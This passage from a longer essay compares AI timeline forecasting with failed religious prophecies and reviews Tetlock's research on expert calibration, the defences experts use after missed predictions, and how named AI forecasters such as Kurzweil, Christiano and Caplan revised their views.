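The religious-studies scholar Robert Geraci developed the comparison most fully, in a 2008 article and a 2010 book, both titled *Apocalyptic AI*. He read popular books by Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and other enthusiasts alongside ancient Jewish and Christian texts about the end of the world, and found the same structure in both. In both, people suffer from the limits of their bodies in a flawed world, but history is heading towards a moment when a new world will replace this one and people will live there for ever in a better form. In the ancient texts God gives people new bodies, while in the modern books they copy their minds into machines.

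James Hughes, a sociologist who supports using technology to enhance human abilities, applied the comparison to disasters as well as to hopes. His chapter "Millennial Tendencies in Responses to Apocalyptic Threats" appeared in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), co-edited by Nick Bostrom. Hughes worried that people who think about the end of the world easily become fatalistic, exaggerate their hopes or fears, or come to believe that a small enlightened group will decide how history turns out. He did not conclude that the threats were imaginary. He thought these habits of thought were almost unavoidable in public discussion of catastrophe, and wanted people to notice them in themselves.

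In a 2007 essay, *Every Cause Wants to Be a Cult*, Yudkowsky argued that any group with a shared purpose tends to drift towards flattering its leaders and shutting out critics unless its members work against it. If he is right, cult-like behaviour is common in human groups and is little evidence about whether a group's cause is good. This is a fair reply to people who treat a group's resemblance to a cult as a refutation of its claims, but it doesn't show that Yudkowsky's own circle has avoided the fault.

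Geraci's argument also depends on which authors he read. He chose books written for the public by people who were excited about the future, the kind of AI writing most likely to resemble religious texts. In the 1972 survey of computer scientists, about 40% thought human-level machines would take more than fifty years, longer than most of them could expect to live. If hope of personal salvation had shaped the dates, older forecasters would probably have predicted shorter waits. AI Impacts found that they didn't, even in a collection that included many of Geraci's futurists.

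### Checking the AI cases

It is hard to measure how closely AI forecasting resembles prophecy in structure, so looking for particular behaviour is more useful. Critics who call AI forecasts prophecy usually mean that forecasters move dates without explanation, count misses as successes, and recruit harder after failures.

Musk fits the first description because he moved his date from the end of 2026 to the end of 2027 without explaining what had changed. Kokotajlo and Lifland also moved their dates by years, but they published their reasons and estimated how much each contributed to the change.

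An explanation for a failed prediction is useful only if someone could find out if it was wrong. Jensen and Chase explained every failure at length, but nobody could have checked Jensen's claim that a "spiritual earthquake" had replaced the physical one he expected in 1991. By contrast, METR tested one of Kokotajlo and Lifland's explanations in its study of Anthropic, and the results suggested that their correction had gone too far.

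Yudkowsky's early dates fall between these cases. He gave a reason for moving them, but it was an untested theory of his own. When the predictions failed, he didn't reinterpret them as successes, and he later went further than Martin by disowning his early writing.

Kurzweil graded himself far more generously than the volunteers did, and he is the clearest example of someone counting misses as successes. He used the Montana sect's second explanation, that another event had fulfilled the prediction, when he counted phones in shirt pockets as computers embedded in clothing. But the sceptic Rodney Brooks did much the same when he declined to count San Francisco's driverless taxis against his forecast, so generous grading is a poor way to tell believers in powerful AI from doubters.

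Other forecasters have admitted that they were wrong. Paul Christiano conceded his bet on the Mathematical Olympiad, and after GPT-4 passed Caplan's exam, Caplan wrote that his base rates had failed him. Christiano had also said, three years before the result, how much he would change his mind if he lost. None of the religious leaders described here did anything similar, and it would have been hard for them. Jensen had written that a religion unable to predict the exact moment of the apocalypse lacked divine guidance, so by his own standard even a small error would have meant that his religion lacked it.

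Ordinary members of the religious groups didn't recruit harder after a prophecy failed, so harder recruiting is a poor test of whether a prediction resembles prophecy. The AI founders' failed predictions seem to have discouraged new ones, since public predictions of human-level AI nearly stopped for two decades while the field turned to narrow commercial programs. Members of the Montana group similarly replaced preparations for the end with goals they could achieve, which Balch and his co-workers call goal displacement. In AI, the change of goals may also have been a sensible response to learning that the original problem was harder than it had looked.

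Researchers testing whether AI forecasters recruit more after a predicted date passes would need to measure how much each forecaster campaigned before the date as well as after it. This would avoid the mistake Kelly found in *When Prophecy Fails*. They would also need to account for news, because someone who campaigns more in 2026 than in 2024 may be responding to AI developments in between.

Most AI forecasts don't meet Festinger's five conditions. A forecaster who gives a median date has no deep conviction about it. The evidence of failure is also often disputable, as in the argument about whose code Dario Amodei's prediction referred to. Yudkowsky may have come closest around 2000, when he had founded an organisation to build the AI he was predicting.

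Probabilities could also serve as excuses prepared in advance, like the remarks that Montana members made before each date. A forecaster who says 30% can explain away either outcome, but readers can check the calibration of many such forecasts. They can't do this with Altman's "may", or with Chase's statement that he didn't care whether the bombing came "today, tomorrow, or next year".

The comparison also doesn't explain many of the errors in the AI record. Many AI forecasts since 2021 failed because the event came sooner than the forecasters expected, while every religious date described here failed because the event didn't happen. A reluctance to give up hope or fear of the end doesn't explain why forecasters chose dates that were too late.

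### Why the resemblance can't settle the question

Even a perfect match between AI forecasters and these religious groups would be only weak evidence about whether AI is dangerous. Suppose 90% of groups that wrongly fear a disaster make the kinds of excuses Melton describes, and so do 60% of groups that rightly fear one, because their members have the same human tendencies. Seeing such excuses should then lower a 10% estimate of the danger to about 7%. To lower it much further, we would need to know that groups with well-founded fears rarely make such excuses, and nobody has studied that.

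We can better judge whether to rely on a forecaster by looking at how they hold their beliefs. If their only reason for a date is that they feel sure of it, and they have reinterpreted every earlier miss, their next date gives us almost no information. The event may still happen, for reasons unrelated to theirs. The Pentecostal group left its shelters still believing, on the word of a woman who thought God spoke through her, that nuclear war was close. Hardyck and Braden published their study of the group in 1962, and in October of that year the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over missiles in Cuba.

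## Research on calibration and on how forecasters explain misses

Experts with no religious stake in a prediction also make excuses when it fails. The psychologist Philip Tetlock documented this in a study of political forecasting that began in the 1980s and ran for almost twenty years. He had recorded the experts' probabilities beforehand, so he could compare how much they changed their minds after a miss with how much they should have.

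### Tetlock's study of political experts

About 280 people took part, including economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists. They made some 28,000 predictions, according to Gardner and Tetlock's *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (2011). A review of their later book, *Superforecasting*, gives the number as 82,361. The larger figure probably counts the probability of each answer separately, since many questions had three possible answers and 82,361 divided by three is about 27,500.

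A typical question was whether a country's economy would grow by less than 1.75%, by 1.75% to 3.25%, or by more. Collins explains in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment* that the experts divided ten points among the answers. Tetlock measured their calibration and their discrimination, which is how well they gave high probabilities to what happened and low ones to what didn't. He compared them with an imaginary chimpanzee that gives every answer the same chance, with simple rules that predict more of the same, and with formal statistical models.

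The average expert did slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than simple rules. Statistical models beat everyone. Specialists predicted no better in their own field than experts from other fields did. LeCompte's *Expert Political Judgment*, a chapter-by-chapter review with the same title as Tetlock's 2005 book, reports that experts also expected too much change, and that specialists were more prone to this mistake.

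The experts in the study did much better than a group of Berkeley undergraduates, so the common claim that it proves experts know nothing goes too far. Bryan Caplan, the economist who later bet against AI on his exams, pointed out that the questions were hard and the answer options were all plausible. Forecasters could not choose absurd answers, such as growth of a million per cent, which greatly raised the score that random guessing would get.

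Some experts consistently forecast better than others, and the difference lay in how they thought. Tetlock divided them into hedgehogs and foxes, terms he took from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Hedgehogs apply one big idea to everything, while foxes combine many small ideas and are less sure of the result. The hedgehogs did worse than random guessing. The foxes did better, and sometimes beat the simple rules too. Political views, qualifications and access to secret information made no such difference.

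The hedgehogs' errors largely cancelled out, because some overestimated the chance of an outcome and others overestimated the chance of its opposite. The average of their forecasts was about as accurate as the foxes' average and more accurate than 95% of individual hedgehogs. So a forecaster with one big theory can be inaccurate alone and still improve a group's average forecast.

Foxes, however, were especially prone to overestimating the probability of detailed scenarios. Tetlock split the question of whether Quebec would leave Canada into such scenarios, and the probabilities forecasters gave them should have added up to 1. The totals averaged 1.58 overall and 2.09 among foxes. Each scenario seemed more likely once people had imagined it in detail. *AI 2027* describes its events month by month, so its readers should expect the same effect.

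### Seven defences

LeCompte lists the explanations that experts gave when a prediction failed:

1. The conditions for the forecast were never met, so it wasn't a fair test.
2. An unlikely shock from outside changed the outcome.
3. It nearly happened.
4. It will still happen, and only the timing was off.
5. Nobody can predict such things.
6. It was the right mistake to make, because the opposite error would have been worse.
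7. It was bad luck.

Any of these explanations can be true, but Tetlock was suspicious because experts applied them unevenly. Many said their own prediction had nearly come true, but almost nobody excused a rival on those grounds. Some who began the study confident of their skill sounded by the end as though they thought forecasting was futile.

Tetlock also rescored the forecasts as the experts had asked, with partial credit for near misses and lighter penalties for the "right" mistakes. The hedgehogs, who used the defences more, gained from the credit for near misses because they had more misses to excuse. But they caught up with the foxes only if he made the credit implausibly large.

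Many experts also misremembered their own predictions. They recalled giving higher probabilities to events that happened than they had, and they remembered their rivals' forecasts as worse than they were. This is a reason to be careful with Marvin Minsky's recollection that he and John McCarthy had expected an intelligent machine to take four to four hundred years.

### How far the experts changed their minds

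Tetlock compared the experts' revisions with the change that their own stated odds required. Suppose an expert is 80% sure of a theory. The theory gives an outcome a 20% chance, the rival theory gives it 60%, and it happens. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities, then says that confidence in the theory should fall to

(0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.6) ≈ 57%.

That is a drop of 23 percentage points. After a miss, foxes typically made 59% of the required adjustment and hedgehogs only 19%. In this example, the fox would end at about 67% and the hedgehog at 76%. Some hedgehogs became more confident after being wrong.

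When a prediction came true, though, hedgehogs moved 80% of the required distance and foxes 60%. Suppose the next event is a success as strong as the earlier failure, so that a perfect reasoner would return to 80%. The fox returns to about 78%, but the hedgehog rises to 87%. A hedgehog who is right half the time therefore becomes steadily more certain.

### What improved accuracy in the tournaments

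In 2011 IARPA, an American intelligence research agency, began a forecasting tournament among five teams. Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited about 2,400 volunteers and tested ways to make them more accurate. In a class transcribed by Edge (2015), Tetlock attributed the project's success mainly to choosing good forecasters, letting them work together, training them, and adjusting the pooled forecast with an algorithm.

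Selecting superforecasters had the largest measured effect. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) put the gain from selection at 25–40% and the gain from training at 8–12%. Tetlock said in another Edge transcript that a training module of about an hour improved accuracy by about 10%, though he thought practice mattered more in the long run.

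The project put people in teams and taught them to question one another precisely and to disagree without giving offence. The best forecasters also distinguished more finely between probabilities, saying 65% where others would say "likely". Pavel Atanasov and colleagues later found that people who updated their forecasts often and in small steps were more accurate than those who made rare, large changes.

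The algorithm gave more weight to forecasters with good records, then moved the average further from 50%. Moving the average makes sense when forecasters have different evidence. If two people start from even odds and each reaches 70% on independent evidence, their combined evidence justifies about 84%. If both reached 70% by reading the same report, the combined forecast should stay at 70%. Forecasts about AI often rely on shared evidence, as when several people moved their dates after the same METR report in November 2026.

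All these gains come from short-range questions. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) considered how well the project's lessons would carry over to forecasts of ten years or more, and found that most of the project's forecasts looked one to six months ahead.

### Forecasts beyond five years

Muehlhauser had hoped to learn from old long-range forecasts, but most were impossible to score. A 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 can be checked, and it was slightly too high. A 1964 forecast that automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000 is hard to score because it is unclear whether a chess computer, or a program that does well only on IQ tests, would count.

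Even the precise forecasts seldom came with probabilities or a simple rule to compare them against, so a high score could just mean that the questions were easy. In many of the projects, nobody seems to have planned to check the forecasts. Muehlhauser commissioned a new audit of old forecasts, but many of the same problems made its results hard to learn from.

One audit he lists, by Richard Albright (2002), examined a hundred technical innovations that in 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had called very likely. Fewer than half had arrived by the end of the century, but about 80% of those in computers and communications had. Albright attributed the higher rate to steady long-term trends in the underlying technology.

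Tetlock doubted for years that political forecasters could predict events ten years ahead. In 2015 he wrote that his experts' accuracy had "declined toward chance five years out". Muehlhauser looked up the scores and found a smaller decline than that phrase had led him to expect. By 2022 the project's oldest forecasts had reached their target dates, and Tetlock and colleagues could score predictions made 25 years earlier.

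Thirteen people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 predicted which countries would openly become nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also predicted which borders would change. The scores below are averages over all three periods.

| Subject | Share that changed within 25 years | Specialists' Brier score | Other forecasters' Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 12% | 0.034 | 0.057 |
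| Borders and secession | 23% | 0.097 | 0.092 |

Specialists in nuclear weapons clearly did better than the others, even at 25 years, when they scored about 0.05 (lower is better). A rule that always predicted no change would have scored 0.12. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2023), a follow-up, calculates that a government that acted whenever the specialists' five-year forecast reached 30% would have caught 82% of the new nuclear powers, with false alarms in 4% of the other cases. Specialists in border disputes had no advantage.

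Poast (2023), in *Prediction in international relations is hard sometimes*, suggests that a well-read outsider is more likely to miss important facts about nuclear weapons than about border disputes, because nuclear weapons are more technical. AI may be similar, since experts predicted AI benchmark results more accurately than superforecasters did in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. However, Jacob Steinhardt's earlier forecasts show that a specialist can also do worse.

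The study also found that most people whose five-year forecast was 10% or more raised it too little for longer periods. An event with a steady 10% chance of happening in any five years has a 19% chance in ten years and a 41% chance in 25. The same error could help explain why respondents to the AI Impacts surveys implied a longer wait when they gave probabilities for fixed periods than when they named the years themselves.

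### Fast and accelerating change

Very little of this research covers rapid change. Tetlock and colleagues chose to study things that seldom change, to give long-range forecasting a fair chance, and they concede that they posed "easy questions in a placid period of history". The forecasters were few and spent about a minute on each country. The study shows that people can sometimes predict which slow-changing things will change, but it did not test whether they can predict a technology whose progress speeds up.

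The skills that win political forecasting tournaments may make forecasts about AI worse. Sempere argues in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* that short-range questions reward people for expecting things to change slowly.

In 1997, for example, the nuclear specialists gave nuclear war a 5% chance within ten years, and everyone else gave it 13%. No nuclear war happened, so the specialists scored better, but a single war would have reversed the ranking.

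Tetlock's experts expected too much political change. Forecasters who learned from that study and predicted less change would usually have done worse on AI benchmarks since 2021. Forecasters with strong general records also disagree about AI. Sempere's group, Samotsvety, expected more from the technology than the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament did.

Dan Luu audited futurists' predictions and found that people who applied one big idea to everything generally predicted badly, even when the idea was right. One example he gives is the supreme importance of faster computer chips. The better predictors knew their subject deeply and habitually studied their own errors. This supports Tetlock's preference for foxes, though Luu gives more credit to specialist knowledge. Holden Karnofsky, who then led Open Philanthropy, looked at other audits and judged the futurists' record "fine". Both verdicts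 rest on small and differently chosen sets of predictions, so neither is much evidence of how a typical technology forecaster performs.

### Eight reactions to a miss about AI

The table applies Tetlock's list to AI forecasters who have had time to respond to a failed prediction. The first four rows cover people who expected powerful AI early, and the other four cover people who were more doubtful, at least about the prediction in question.

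| Forecaster | Prediction and miss | Explanation | Defence | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | Detailed forecasts for 2009; volunteers rated under half true | Many were only a few years early | Only the timing was off | None; still expects a machine to pass the Turing test by 2029 |
| Hinton | AI would outperform radiologists within five years of 2016; it didn't | Meant image analysis only; right about direction | Only the timing was off | Narrower claim, no new probability |
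| Musk | AI smarter than any person by end of 2025; missed | None that he has published | None stated | One year later, then another year for a narrower claim |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland | Under 4% chance of so large a research speed-up by November 2026; METR estimated that it had happened | Wrong estimates or a flawed model | None | Superhuman AI researcher now likely in 2027 |
| Brooks | No driverless taxi service in a major US city before 2032; one already runs in San Francisco | Remote staff help the cars | Conditions not met | None |
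| Caplan | AI would not get As on his exams by 2029; GPT-4 got one in 2023 | His base rates had failed | Unfair test, soon withdrawn | Cut his chance of winning the bet to 10–15% |
| Christiano | 8% chance of Olympiad gold by 2025; AI won it | Overestimated the difficulty; progress was unusually fast | None | Had promised to raise transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40% |
| Matthews | AI risk was a distraction for a charitable movement (2015); he now says he was wrong | Trusted the silence of mainstream institutions | None | Large, but without a number |

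Among these eight people, both camps use the defences. Kurzweil and Hinton say their timing was off, while Brooks argues that the event doesn't qualify. We can't tell from them which camp makes more excuses, because the group is small and includes only people who either published an explanation or were criticised for not doing so.

Only Christiano's case allows a check like Tetlock's, because he published the size of his revision in advance. His rise from 25% to 40% doubles the odds, from 1:3 to 2:3, which matches the credit he had promised Eliezer Yudkowsky. Caplan moved further. He had taken an even-money bet, which implies that he thought he had at least a 50% chance of winning, and a fall from 50% to 10–15% divides the odds by about six to nine.

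Dylan Matthews's case is different because he had made no dated forecast. As a journalist in 2015, he attended an effective altruism conference expecting to hear about malaria nets, and found people talking mostly about AI. He wrote a Vox article warning that a speculative worry was distracting the movement from the world's poorest people. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews (2026) writes that it is "extremely, extremely obvious that I was wrong".

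His explanation is more useful than most because he names the rules of thumb that misled him. He had assumed that if AI were so important, computer scientists would be issuing joint warnings and insurers would be preparing for a shock. He now thinks those groups were worse at prediction, or less interested in it, than he had thought. He had also disliked anything that sounded like futurism. He took self-driving cars seriously because companies were already testing them, but not the idea of a machine that could outsmart people.

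Matthews has changed his attitude more than his forecasts. He still doubts that the economy will grow by 30% a year and that AI will run robot factories in the desert, but he no longer dismisses such predictions without listening. He now trusts the people who worried about AI early "much, much more", and cites the accurate forecasts that Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford made for 2025.

That last step deserves some caution, because the growth of AI shows that those people were right to think it important, but they could still be wrong about the danger. Matthews chose members of the group who had predicted well, and he acknowledges that the Extropians, an earlier circle of technological optimists, did badly with the same kind of reasoning. He also now works for the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety, so his colleagues are among the people he has come to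 trust. This doesn't make his admission less honest, but a record of all the group's forecasts would be better evidence than its successes alone.

### When "only the timing was off" is fair

This defence is the most common one in AI and the hardest to judge, because it is sometimes right. A simple calculation helps. Suppose an optimist gives an event a median wait of 5 years and a sceptic gives it 20, and both assume a constant yearly chance. For a median wait of m years, the probability density that the event happens at time t is

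f(t) = (ln 2 / m) × 2^(−t/m).

Once the event has happened, the ratio of the probability densities the two forecasters gave for the date it happened shows which of them the evidence favours. Until then, we compare the probabilities they gave that it would not have happened by now.

| What has happened | Who gains |
|---|---|
| Nothing after 7 years | Sceptic, by 2.1 to 1 |
| The event, at 7 years | Optimist, by 1.9 to 1 |
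| The event, at 20 years | Sceptic, by 2 to 1 |

In the second row, the optimist was two years late but still made the better forecast, and would have done so for any wait up to about 13 years. Eric Schmidt deserves similar credit for his prediction of AI mathematicians, which came true about two months after its one-year deadline. Herbert Simon's chess prediction was too far off to earn the same credit. He said ten years and it took forty, the same ratio as in the last row, so a rival who had said forty would have made the better forecast.

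The defence that "only the timing was off" works only after the event has happened. Until then, the optimist in the first row can't know whether the date or the whole idea was wrong, so the defence is a new forecast and needs a new date. Hinton's remark that he was right about the direction has no date, so it can't be refuted, however many radiologists are employed.

Kokotajlo and Lifland handled a delay better by publishing new dates for the rest of *AI 2027*. Because they had committed to those dates, they could tell within months that they had probably moved them too far.

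To claim afterwards to have been roughly right, a forecaster must also have given some chance to a later date. The optimist in the example gave a 38% chance of waiting more than seven years. Someone who declared an event certain within five years gave no chance to a longer wait, and can't make that claim. Forecasters should also allow their rivals the same margin of error. If an early date can be off by two years without counting as wrong, so can a sceptic's late date.

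Some of Tetlock's hedgehogs used a broader version of the defence, saying that his questions were too short-term and that deep historical trends would eventually prove them right. They believed in different and often opposite trends, so only a few of them could be right. People who expect AGI soon and people who expect another AI winter can both appeal to the long run, but at most one group will be right.

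### Practices the evidence supports

Giving probabilities for several dates would prevent many of these arguments. Tetlock and colleagues recommend asking forecasters first whether an event will ever happen, then, assuming it will, by what dates it is 25%, 50% and 75% likely to have happened. Their forecasters had to answer either 0% or 10% for unlikely events, and 65% of all answers were zero. For catastrophes, Tetlock and colleagues also recommend logarithmic scores instead of Brier scores.

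Forecasters can also say in advance what would change their minds. In 2011 Gardner and Tetlock proposed that both sides of a policy debate should specify the conditions under which they would say "I was wrong". The 2023 paper builds on this with "reputational bets", in which both sides agree beforehand how far a result should change their minds, much as Christiano did before the Olympiad. Independent reviewers would then watch for people who try to back out.

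This remains a proposal, and nobody has shown that such promises make forecasts more accurate, but they rule out most of the seven defences in advance. A forecaster could state, for instance, that a delay of up to two years counts as a partial success and any longer delay as a failure. Brooks would have had no argument about San Francisco's taxis if he had said in 2018 whether remote human help disqualified a service.

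The evidence for regular scoring is stronger. Weather forecasters are among the best-calibrated professionals studied, and Gardner and Tetlock attribute this to making explicit predictions and revising them after quick, clear feedback. People who forecast AI progress can get similar feedback from questions about benchmarks, revenue or employment that resolve within a year. Scorekeepers should also score a simple rule, such as extending the current trend, because without that comparison easy questions make everyone look skilful.

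Public demand for such scores has been weak. Tetlock found that experts who appeared more often in the media tended to be more overconfident, which suggests that audiences reward certainty. Gardner and Tetlock tell a story about the economist Kenneth Arrow, who found as a statistician in the Second World War that the army's month-long weather forecasts were worthless. His superiors replied that the commanding general knew this but needed them "for planning purposes".

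Good scores on one-year questions may also be a poor guide to forecasts about AGI or extinction, since short-term accuracy in the 2022 tournament was almost unrelated to estimates of catastrophic risk. We can use a long record of scored forecasts to find people who are careful with probabilities and admit their errors, but we can't yet use it to decide which of them to believe about the next twenty years.
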